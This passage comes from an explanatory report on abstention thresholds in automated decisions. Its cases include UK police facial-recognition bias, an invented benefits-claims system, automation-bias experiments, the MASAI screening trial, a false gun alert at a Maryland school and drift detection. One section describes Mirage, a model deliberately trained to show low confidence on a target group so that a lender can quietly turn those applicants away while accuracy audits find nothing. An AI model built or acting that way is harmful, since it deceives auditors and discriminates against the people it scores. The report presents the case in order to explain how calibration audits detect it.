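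Lenders and colleagues tried to reduce the gap through the abstention rule. Their system looks for subgroups that receive an unfavourable prediction far more often than otherwise similar people. For a person in such a subgroup, it compares the outcomes of the ten most similar people in a favoured group, such as white men, with those of the ten most similar people outside that group. If the difference is large, the system treats the prediction as unfair and withholds it, even when the model is confident.

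One test used US data to predict whether people had high or low incomes. At 80% coverage with ordinary abstention, the rate of missed high earners differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. This gap was wider than with no abstention because the rate fell only for white men and rose for others. The new rule cut the largest gap between groups to 20 points. With one type of model, accuracy was 80% under the new rule, 83% under ordinary abstention and 78% with no abstention. The gaps also narrowed on data about reoffending, but by less.

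One part of the design needs caution, because the system reverses a prediction without human review when the prediction looks unfair and the model is unsure. Lenders and colleagues expect people to use the system's explanations to review predictions that look unfair but that the model is confident about. They leave a study of how reviewers use those explanations to future work.

### Facial recognition in the UK Police National Database

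The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people police have detained. Officers search it with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, and an algorithm scores how similar each stored face is to that picture. The search returns faces that score above a match threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter here. If no face scores above it, the system in effect abstains. A trained operator and an investigator are supposed to check each match, so a match is not an accepted decision like those in the claims system. But the threshold still determines whose faces they look at, and a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

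The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested Cognitec's algorithm for the Home Office, the interior ministry. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the institute's report, gives the results of 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database and 3,914 for people who were not. In the table, "Found" is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person, and "False" is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned anyone.

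| Match threshold | Found: White | Found: Asian | Found: Black | False: White | False: Asian | False: Black | False: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

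The inequality is in missed matches at a threshold of 0.90 and in false matches at 0.80. The average for Black subjects at 0.80 combines very different false positive rates, 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Ratios between groups can also be misleading. The false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times that for White women at 0.80 and only about five times at 0.70, but the gap between them grew from 10 percentage points to 57.

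Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a stricter threshold, and the share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads. In its own documents, the council acknowledged that the change greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but recorded the forces' view that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". It reversed the change the following month. The policing inspectorate later dated both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

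The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how much useful information the police lost, because the published figures do not separate the missing matches that would have led to the right person from those that would have led to an innocent one. To judge the forces' complaint, someone would have had to follow up a sample of the matches that only the looser threshold returned.

The Home Office replied that people check every match before police act on it. Its *Summary* (2025) adds that matches count as intelligence, not evidence, that the police had reissued their training and guidance, and that the ministry had bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. It also reports that at the setting police use, the current algorithm found the right person in over 99% of test searches. Officials would not disclose that setting, but in the laboratory's results only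 thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach 99%. At those thresholds, the false positive rate for Black subjects was at least about 5.5%. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The algorithm probably performs worse in police work than it did in the test. The 401 people in the test came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and they posed for cameras and phones. Their faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, although lighting and expression often varied. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the share of people found in the test only from 99.0% to 97.4%, but in police use it cut the number of searches that returned possible matches by three quarters. Blurred or badly lit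 CCTV pictures may explain much of that difference, if even correct matches score low on them. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test database of 180,000 images. In the laboratory's later test of another company's algorithm, a list ten times as long produced about ten times as many false positives.

The evidence is also stronger for some group differences than for others. The rate for Black women is based on 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but it is so far above the rate for Black men that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence for a difference between White and Black subjects in matches found at 0.90 is weaker (p = 0.033). The laboratory ran more than a dozen significance tests without a correction for multiple comparisons, and this result would not be statistically significant with one.

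### What changed in 2026

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that it could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, but it found weaknesses in the human checks the Home Office relied on. According to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. Biometric Update reports that a match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence, and that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had audited at least the required number of searches, and that 22 sent incomplete figures or none.

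Thames Valley Police's software wrongly matched Alvi Choudhury to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, and officers arrested him at home in Southampton, 100 miles away, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). A single case cannot show whether a looser threshold or a higher error rate for his group caused the error, but it shows that human review does not stop every false match.

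The Home Office had expected to bring the new algorithm into use in 2026, but it is now due in 2027. The government also plans a law that would require independent evidence that such systems are free of bias, and a regulator with the power to pause their use, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that police are still using the old algorithm at biased settings.

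A police force needs group results for its own system. Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, has led to a dispute that shows why. Essex Police wrote that it would use a threshold of at least 0.6 to equalise false positives, but that number came from a test of a different company's algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the system Essex actually used, at a threshold of 55, the share of people found ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men. When Cambridge University researchers tested the same threshold with paid actors, the system found only 50.7% overall.

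Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the laboratory did not consider the difference between groups statistically significant, but that the Cambridge researchers found the system significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly. A non-significant difference in a test of a few hundred people therefore doesn't establish that groups fare equally. Identifying one group correctly more often can also be unfair, since Black people on a watchlist would be more likely to be stopped than White people on the same list.

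### One threshold, group thresholds or group limits

An organisation that finds a gap between groups can keep one threshold for everyone, set a different threshold for each group, or require every group's error rate to stay within a limit.

| Rule | What it equalises | Group data it needs | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | The score at which the system abstains | Group labels in the test data, to see the effects | The common rule may put one group at a disadvantage |
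| A threshold per group | One chosen rate, such as selective risk or coverage | The group of every person at the moment of decision | The system treats people differently because of their group |
| A limit per group | The highest error rate any group may face | Enough labelled test cases from every group | Meeting the limit may mean more holds for one group |

One threshold gives equal protection only if a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. In the invented claims system, a score of 0.02 corresponds to a risk of 8% in one group and 1.3% in the other. The agency could recalibrate the scores separately for each group, but it would then be using a person's birthplace to decide whether to hold their claim. That raises the same legal difficulty as setting a separate threshold for each group.

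In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally forbids treating someone less favourably because of race or sex, even for a good purpose. It permits a rule that applies to everyone but disadvantages a group if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. US law forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. It is less clear whether sending a claim to an official counts as less favourable treatment, because the claimant waits longer but may get a better decision. An organisation should take legal advice before it makes a threshold depend on a characteristic such as race or sex.

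Group thresholds are also hard to apply in the police case, because officers are looking for an unknown person and would have to guess the suspect's ethnicity from the picture. If they used 0.85 for Black suspects and 0.80 for White ones, the false positive rates in the test would be 0.6% and 0.04%, closer than under a common threshold of 0.80. But the false positives were concentrated among Black women, and a threshold based on ethnicity alone would also apply to Black men. Black men had few false positives at 0.80, so the stricter threshold would only lower the share of them found, from 98.9% to 95.3%.

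The police can set a limit for each group and still use one threshold, as long as that threshold meets the limit in every group. If the limit is 1% false positives in each combination of ethnicity and sex, only 0.90 passes among the five tested thresholds, since the rate for Black women was 1.2% at 0.85. But at 0.90, the algorithm found 99% of Asian men and only 83% of Black men. If the police also required it to find at least 95% of people in every group, none of the five thresholds would pass. They would have to test values between 0.85 and 0.90, accept a looser limit or replace the algorithm.

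The hypothetical benefits agency faces a similar choice if it sets a 3% limit for each group. All 800 accepted claims from people born abroad have the same score, so no threshold can separate the safe ones from the rest, and officials would have to decide all of them. With a 5% error rate, they would make 40 errors instead of the system's 64. The reviews would cost 32,000 and prevent 24 errors worth 9,600 in total. They would therefore fail the cost rule, and the agency would have to justify them by arguing that no group should face six times the risk of others.

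The agency would do better to correct the cause. It could hold any claim in which the claimant's name does not exactly match the earnings record. This check needs no information about birthplace, and it would protect people who changed their names when they married. The agency may still hold more claims from people born abroad, so it should compare waiting times as well as errors.

### Abstention that keeps people out

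The gaps described so far are accidental, but an organisation can also create one on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Because a regulator might notice if it rejected them, the lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a long review with extra demands, until many give up. Its records then show few rejections, and the system appears cautious.

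The researchers built such a system, called Mirage, to show that this is practical. The lender chooses a target group, for example people in one occupation, and trains the model normally on everyone else. For the target group, it trains the model to give the right answer with low confidence. With *C* possible answers, the right one should receive a probability of

ε + (1 − ε) / C

and each of the others (1 − ε) / C. With two answers and ε = 0.2, the model gives 60% to the right answer and 40% to the wrong one. Its risk score is 0.40, so a threshold of 0.15 holds every such applicant. An audit of accuracy finds nothing wrong because the model's answers are still right, and the lender can use them privately.

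An audit of calibration can reveal the manipulation. If the model gives 60% confidence to hundreds of applicants and is right about nearly all of them, the scores greatly overstate the risk. The auditor needs cases with known answers that include the target group, and must know that the scores come from the model in use. Confidential Guardian provides this assurance with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove a calculation is correct without revealing the model. The proof shows whether the calibration error on the auditor's cases is below a published limit.

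An overall calibration figure can hide large errors in the scores of a small target group. If the group makes up 3% of the audit cases and its scores are off by 40 percentage points, it adds only 1.2 points to the average error. The auditor should therefore calculate calibration separately for each group that might be a target. Poor calibration for a group doesn't prove intent, because poor training can also make a model underconfident. Even if the scores are well calibrated for every group, the lender could still make the review harder for some applicants than for others.

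An organisation can look for the same pattern in its own held cases, even without cryptography. In the invented claims system, 78% of held decisions would have been right, which matches their risk score of 0.22. If one group's held decisions had equally high scores but nearly all of them would have been right, the system is holding that group's cases without good reason.

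## Handling the cases the system does not decide

Abstaining reduces harm only if what happens next is better than the decision the system withheld. In the invented month, the system would have got 440 of the 2,000 held claims (22%) wrong, while officials with a 5% error rate would get 100 wrong. But 5% is their error rate across all claims, and the held ones are more likely to involve missing payslips or several employers, which make them harder for people too. If officials also get 22% of the held claims wrong, the agency has paid for 2,000 reviews and prevented no errors. It should therefore measure its officials' accuracy on held claims specifically.

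### Four routes for a held case

Besides flagging a case or refusing it, an organisation can ask for more information or fall back on a simpler rule. The table applies these four routes to the hypothetical benefits agency.

| Route | When it makes sense | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flag to an official | A person can find out more or judge better than the system | The agency pays for the review, and the claimant waits |
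| Ask for more information | Something specific is missing, such as a payslip | The claimant has to find it, and waits |
| Apply a simpler rule | A provisional decision is better than none | The claimant if the rule pays too little, the public if it pays too much |
| Refuse | Another service can decide soon | The claimant, almost entirely |

Asking the claimant for more information takes the agency little effort, because the system can score the claim again once a missing payslip arrives. Asking doesn't help when the file is complete and the rules are unclear. The agency should limit how often it asks, or a claimant could spend months sending documents without getting a decision.

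A simpler rule might be to pay last year's amount until an official reviews the claim. Because nobody reviews that payment before it goes out, it is effectively an accepted decision. The agency should test the rule on held claims and include the rule's errors in the silent error rate.

Refusing makes the agency's own figures look best. If one in five of the 2,000 claimants in the invented month gave up after a refusal, 400 people would go without a decision, and the selective risk would include none of them. The system would have decided about 312 of their claims correctly.

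### When there are too few hours for the queue

If a review takes 15 minutes, the 2,000 held claims need 500 hours of work a month. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norwegian breast screening, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) assumed a working year of 180 seven-hour days, after allowing for training, breaks and sick leave. At that rate, one official has 105 hours a month for reviews, so the invented agency needs almost five officials who do nothing else.

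If the agency has only 300 hours for reviews, it can let the queue grow, shorten the reviews, or loosen the threshold so that fewer claims reach the officials. The table assumes that officials correct nine in ten errors when they have 15 minutes and half when they have nine minutes.

| Invented month | Claims reviewed | Wrong decisions issued | What the usual figures show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours available | 2,000, at 15 minutes | 204 | Selective risk of 2% |
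| 300 hours, queue grows | 1,200, at 15 minutes | 186, with 800 claimants still waiting | Selective risk of 2%, and a backlog |
| 300 hours, reviews hurried | 2,000, at 9 minutes | 380 | Selective risk of 2%, no backlog |
| 300 hours, threshold loosened | 1,200, at 15 minutes | 362 | Selective risk of 3.8% |

The backlog grows every month. After six months, 4,800 claims are waiting, and a new claimant has to wait four months for an official to reach her file. For someone behind on rent, a correct decision after four months may be as harmful as a wrong one. An agency with a backlog should at least handle claims in order of how much harm waiting would do.

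Loosening the threshold lets 800 more claims through, and the system gets 176 of them wrong. This breaks the 3% limit the agency certified for its threshold of 0.15. If a manager changes the setting without a new test, the certificate on file no longer describes the control in use. But the log still records the new threshold, so an auditor can find the change.

Hurried approval produces the most errors in this example and is the hardest to detect, because selective risk stays at 2% however carelessly officials handle the held claims. The agency should therefore work out how many hours it has for review before it chooses a threshold, and leave some of them spare. If the number of claims rose by a fifth in one month, the same threshold would create 600 hours of work.

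### How people decide held cases

People tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Held cases also raise the question of what the reviewer should know about the system's part in them.

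Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested different ways of presenting deferred cases to people, using photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An AI model sorted the photographs by whether they contained an animal and deferred to people when it was unsure. The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 deferred photographs. For a quarter of the photographs, participants saw no message about the AI. For the rest, they learned that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, or both.

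Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, but they did not measure this. Showing the AI's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

Showing the AI's prediction did harm because people and the AI found the same photographs difficult. Without seeing a prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is no better than chance. Where the AI was right, many participants already agreed with it, and seeing its prediction alone raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. Where it was wrong, seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points.

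Whether showing the prediction helps depends on how often the AI is right about the cases it holds. Bondi and colleagues selected the photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them. With the same gains and losses as in the study, showing the prediction would help if the AI were right on more than about 63% of held cases, and the invented claims system is right on 78%. Benefits officials will not react exactly as online volunteers do to wildlife photographs, and the researchers doubt that the result holds for other tasks, so an agency should try both versions on its own staff.

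*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a newer experiment, found that telling people about an abstention can also do harm. In the experiment, 259 clinicians in nine US states decided written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, three without AI and then six with it. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which have different treatments. The experiment randomly showed clinicians either all the AI's predictions or a version that replaced the wrong ones with the message "the model defers to you".

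The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong, or on which it deferred.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, where the patient did not have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, where the patient had it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment, which may be the worse mistake in these patients. Studies of such controls often assume that a person who receives a case the system does not decide will judge it as if there were no AI, but these clinicians did not.

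Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing AI prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, although each had ticked a box saying that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn clinicians' attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. The two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, so experience may not explain the difference.

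The experiment has limits. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so almost nine in ten of the hidden predictions were wrong, far more than a real risk score would achieve. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. The cases were also online exercises with no patient at risk.

In the Serengeti test, the AI deferred on the whole image, while in the clinicians' experiment it showed some predictions and withheld another. The invented claims system could likewise mark a claimant's identity and rent as "checked" and leave her income blank, which an official might read as "no problem found". The screen should show that nobody has checked the income and that the official has to decide it.

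### The MASAI screening trial

The largest randomised test of routing by risk score is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read the exams that AI software scored 10 out of 10 for risk, and one read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every exam without AI. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

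| | Routing by AI score | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interim results had shown a 44% lower reading workload. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

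The 76 additional cancers found at screening account for most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%, and the 11 fewer found between screenings account for the rest. If the AI group had found only 262 cancers at screening, the share it found at screening would have been 76.2%. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and these figures do not separate the two.

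The trial is good evidence that a programme can use a score to reduce the number of readers from two to one for most exams, provided that the remaining reader is an experienced radiologist. It does not show how much the routing itself contributed, because the software also marked suspicious areas on the images, and those marks may have made up for the missing second reader. The trial also did not test a system that reports low-scoring exams as normal by itself. It covered only one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system.

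Even a new version of the same software can change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian exams. Of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, 87.1% received a score of 10 from the older version and 93.5% from the newer one. Under the trial's rule, about 13% of those cancers would have gone to a single radiologist with the older version and about 7% with the newer one.

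A 44% cut in reading also frees less time than it seems to. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening exams takes up 9% of the work of radiologists at Norwegian breast centres, so replacing one of the two readers would free 4.5%. If the share of women called back for further tests rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra appointments would take more time than the AI had saved. This did not happen in MASAI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. An organisation planning its review queue should also count the work that reviewers' decisions create for others.

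### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police drew their guns on students outside Kenwood High School in Maryland because an AI system had mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. The system, Omnilert, searches school camera images for weapons and sends each alert to human reviewers, so it never calls the police by itself. The police still came, although the reviewers had recognised the mistake within two minutes.

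The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), except for the dispatch time, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* takes from the students' lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer review the alert and cancel it |
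| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Some accounts, including CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, place the cancellation after the search, which would make the event look like a slow review. The official timeline places it about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

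It is less clear why the principal acted on a cancelled alert. She told the state's inspector general for education that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds, according to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*. She had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, and the inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The students claim in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on the claim.

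On either account, the alert could still lead to action after the reviewers had rejected it. Fifteen people had received it, but only a few were supposed to decide anything. The school system said the rest got it "for awareness purposes". The cancellation arrived as a separate message, and people could still view the original image without seeing it. The principal could also reach the police through the school's officer without going through the reviewers.

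That second path was dangerous because almost all alerts are false or harmless. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. The Baltimore Banner reported in the week of the incident that Omnilert's staff had also reviewed the image first and passed it on as a likely gun. That check may have made the message look more certain than it was.

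In a report on the control, this alert would count as a caught error. To find such failures, an organisation has to follow held cases to the final action and count how often somebody acted against the reviewer's decision. To make them less likely, it should replace the original alert with the cancellation wherever people can open it, and have whoever carries out the action check the current status first. Schools in Charles County, also in Maryland, use Omnilert too, but their alerts go only to the security team. The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County reconsider how many people receive them and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

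### Keeping review real

Officials first need enough time to decide these cases carefully. An organisation can measure how long a careful decision takes by timing officials who are not under pressure, then compare this with the time they spend in practice. Short times do not always mean careless work, since the median reading of a mammogram in Norway took 25 seconds. Hovda and colleagues excluded readings of more than ten minutes because the radiologist had probably been interrupted or had forgotten to log out, so a long time does not prove attention either.

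Reviewers also need the evidence, not just the system's summary of it. The official in the invented agency should see the payslips, the lease, the reason for the hold, and a list of what the system has not checked. If the model misread a payslip, a screen that shows only the extracted figures will hide the error.

Where it can, the agency should have the official record a decision before the system's proposal appears. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each exam without seeing the AI's result. An exam that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. The agency could similarly send a claim to a second official whenever the first official's decision differs from the proposal. This takes more time than checking a proposal, so it has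 to be included in the 15 minutes.

The agency can measure whether officials catch errors by planting test cases, claims with known answers that look like any others in the queue. Suppose it adds 40 claims with a wrong proposal in the invented month, and officials correct 36. The estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 97%. If five officials split the claims equally, each reviews eight, too few to judge anyone individually. The agency should also plant some correct proposals, because otherwise an official who rejected everything would get a perfect result. It must also ensure that no planted claim leads to a payment.

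Planted cases are most useful where real errors are rare. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening radiologists may read hundreds of images a week, and that most show no sign of cancer. So it could take a long time to learn from real cases alone that a radiologist had stopped looking carefully.

The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change, takes little effort to collect but is easy to misread. The table shows three hypothetical teams, each reviewing the same 2,000 held claims with the same 440 errors.

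| Invented team | Proposals changed | Errors corrected | Right proposals spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 440 (22%) | 396 | 44 | 88 |
| Changes claims at random | 440 (22%) | 97 | 343 | 686 |
| Approves almost everything | 100 (5%) | At most 100 | Possibly none | At least 340 |

The careful team and the random team have the same override rate, which even matches the system's error rate, yet one removes most of the errors and the other adds to them. A high override rate therefore cannot prove that review works. A low one can prove that it doesn't, if the agency knows how often the proposals are wrong. Officials cannot correct more errors than the number of proposals they change, so

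share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate of the proposals

The team that approves almost everything overrides 5% of proposals, but 22% are wrong, so it can catch at most 23% of the wrong ones (5% / 22%). If only 2% of the proposals were wrong, an override rate of 5% would be no cause for alarm. A falling override rate may mean that the system has improved or that officials have stopped checking, and the catch rate on planted cases can help to tell which.

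Requiring people to record their reasons makes overrides easier to judge but can also discourage them. Under the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, set out by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, radiologists may overrule an AI finding without explaining why in their report. That makes disagreement easy but leaves an auditor little to examine. The invented agency should ask officials for a short reason whether they approve or change a proposal, because requiring one only for changes would make approval the quicker choice on a busy day.

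## Checking the control after launch

The certificate for the invented claims system covers only claims like those in the test sample. The claims, the model and the claimants' behaviour can all change after launch, so a threshold of 0.15 may let through far more errors than it did in the test. The agency has to keep checking decisions that look ordinary, or it may miss the increase.

### Why a tested threshold can fail

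The most obvious reason a threshold stops working after launch is a new kind of case. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set the cut-off of Google's mammography software on exams from 2016 and ran the software at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without using its results in anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers reset the cut-off after about two weeks, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software still ranked the exams well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, but the old cut-off no longer suited its scores.

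New equipment can have the same effect. In the older exams, the software recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those screened on an earlier model from the same manufacturer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

However, a change in the inputs does not always increase a model's error rate. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, tested an income-prediction model from California in two other places whose populations differed from California's by a similar amount. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

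The mix of decisions can also change while the error rate for each kind of decision stays the same. In the invented claims system, 3% of automatic denials are wrong, compared with 1.9% of payments. If denials doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 of the 8,000 accepted decisions, selective risk would rise only from 2% to 2.1%, but the number of wrongful denials would double from 30 to 60.

People may also adapt to the score. Suppose advisers in the invented example learn that a missing payslip gets a claim held, and start uploading the same payslip twice. This would lower the risk score without lowering the risk. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes fraudsters who change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically normal. A supplier can also update the model, which may suddenly change both its mistakes and what its scores mean.

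### How certified thresholds fared in SHIFT-JEV

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often certified thresholds fail on unfamiliar cases. The study used small language models that choose from a list of options and give each option a probability. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B and the larger Qwen3-4B three times each, with different random seeds, and also tested Phi-4-mini once without further training.

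The calibration data came from four familiar tasks, with 200 cases each: sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions and answering school science questions. Two more tasks, answering a different set of science questions and recognizing emotions in text, represented unfamiliar cases. The researchers fitted the risk score on half of the data and used the other half to certify a threshold with Learn then Test, at a 10% error limit and 90% confidence.

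They then changed the cases in nine ways. Three test sets had new subject matter (bank customers' requests, financial tweets and exam questions), and two had very unequal numbers of news stories per topic. In another, "none of the above" was the right answer to half the requests. The last three reordered the options, reworded them or added a near-duplicate. With three training runs, this gave 27 tests for each Qwen model. The table shows how many tests exceeded the 10% limit, and the average coverage and selective risk.

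| Rule for answering | Qwen3-0.6B: over the limit | Coverage / risk | Qwen3-4B: over the limit | Coverage / risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 43% / 16.0% | 5 of 27 | 56% / 7.7% |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 38% / 6.4% | 3 of 27 | 56% / 4.8% |
| Conformal set with a single option | 14 of 27 | 54% / 24.5% | 9 of 27 | 74% / 12.1% |
| Full system, with thresholds chosen by drift | 4 of 27 | 33% / 5.2% | 6 of 27 | 60% / 6.2% |

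The learned score did better than the top probability, even though both had the same kind of certificate. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single cut-off on the top probability doesn't carry over from tasks with two options to tasks with 77, whereas the learned score takes the number of options into account. The advantage may not extend to other models, since selecting cases by top probability never exceeded the 10% limit with the untrained Phi-4-mini. The conformal sets did badly because their guarantee applies to all cases together, not to the accepted ones alone.

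The averages hide failures on individual test sets. With the learned score, Qwen3-4B had an average selective risk of 4.8% but exceeded the limit on one test set in every training run. In simulated use, it answered about two thirds of the exam questions, and 16% of its answers were wrong. It stayed within the limit on bank requests and financial tweets only because it abstained on all of them. At a 5% limit, the full system had no violations on Qwen3-0.6B because it abstained on every changed case.

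The full system measured how far each input lay from known data and applied a more cautious threshold to unfamiliar inputs. This routing changed little, because the cautious threshold was rarely stricter than the ordinary one. Applying the stricter threshold to every input gave the fewest violations, 3 and 2 of 27, but lowered the coverage of Qwen3-4B by 7 percentage points. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only when they analysed the results, so it still needs a test on new data. The 27 tests are also not independent, because they reuse the same questions across training runs.

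### What drift detectors catch and miss

A drift detector compares recent cases with reference cases and doesn't need to know the correct answers. SHIFT-JEV tested several on simulated streams of 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 cases from a changed source. Some detectors added up small changes in the risk score or in the distance from known data. These detected new subject matter and requests outside the listed options in 97–100% of streams, within 2 to 13 cases on average.

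The same detectors noticed a change in class frequencies in at most 1% of streams. Each news story looked normal and the model was as confident as before, and only the proportions had changed. A test on the predicted labels caught 95% of these changes with Qwen3-0.6B and 99% with Qwen3-4B, after about 36 cases. It compares the number of times the model gave each answer, *O*, with the number expected from the reference data, *E*:

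χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

In the invented claims system, one accepted decision in eight is a denial, so 400 decisions should include about 50 denials and 350 payments. If a week's sample has 80 denials and 320 payments, χ² is 900/50 + 900/350 = 20.6. If the true denial rate were still one in eight, χ² would exceed 3.8 only one time in 20. The agency can run this test using only its own decisions.

The test cannot show whether the change is harmful. In SHIFT-JEV, the unequal news topics did not lower accuracy, because sorting news was easier than the average familiar task. The test also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the 5% target. An alarm from a drift detector is therefore a reason to check decisions, but it does not show that the threshold has failed.

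### Why the abstention rate is a poor alarm

Many organisations already count how many cases they hold. A sudden jump can reveal a real fault, as the recall rate did in London. The rate can also stay flat while errors double, or rise when nothing is wrong with the accepted decisions:

| Invented month | Claims held | Wrong accepted decisions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 160 of 8,000 | 2% |
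| A new payslip layout, which the model misreads with confidence | 20% | 320 of 8,000 | 4% |
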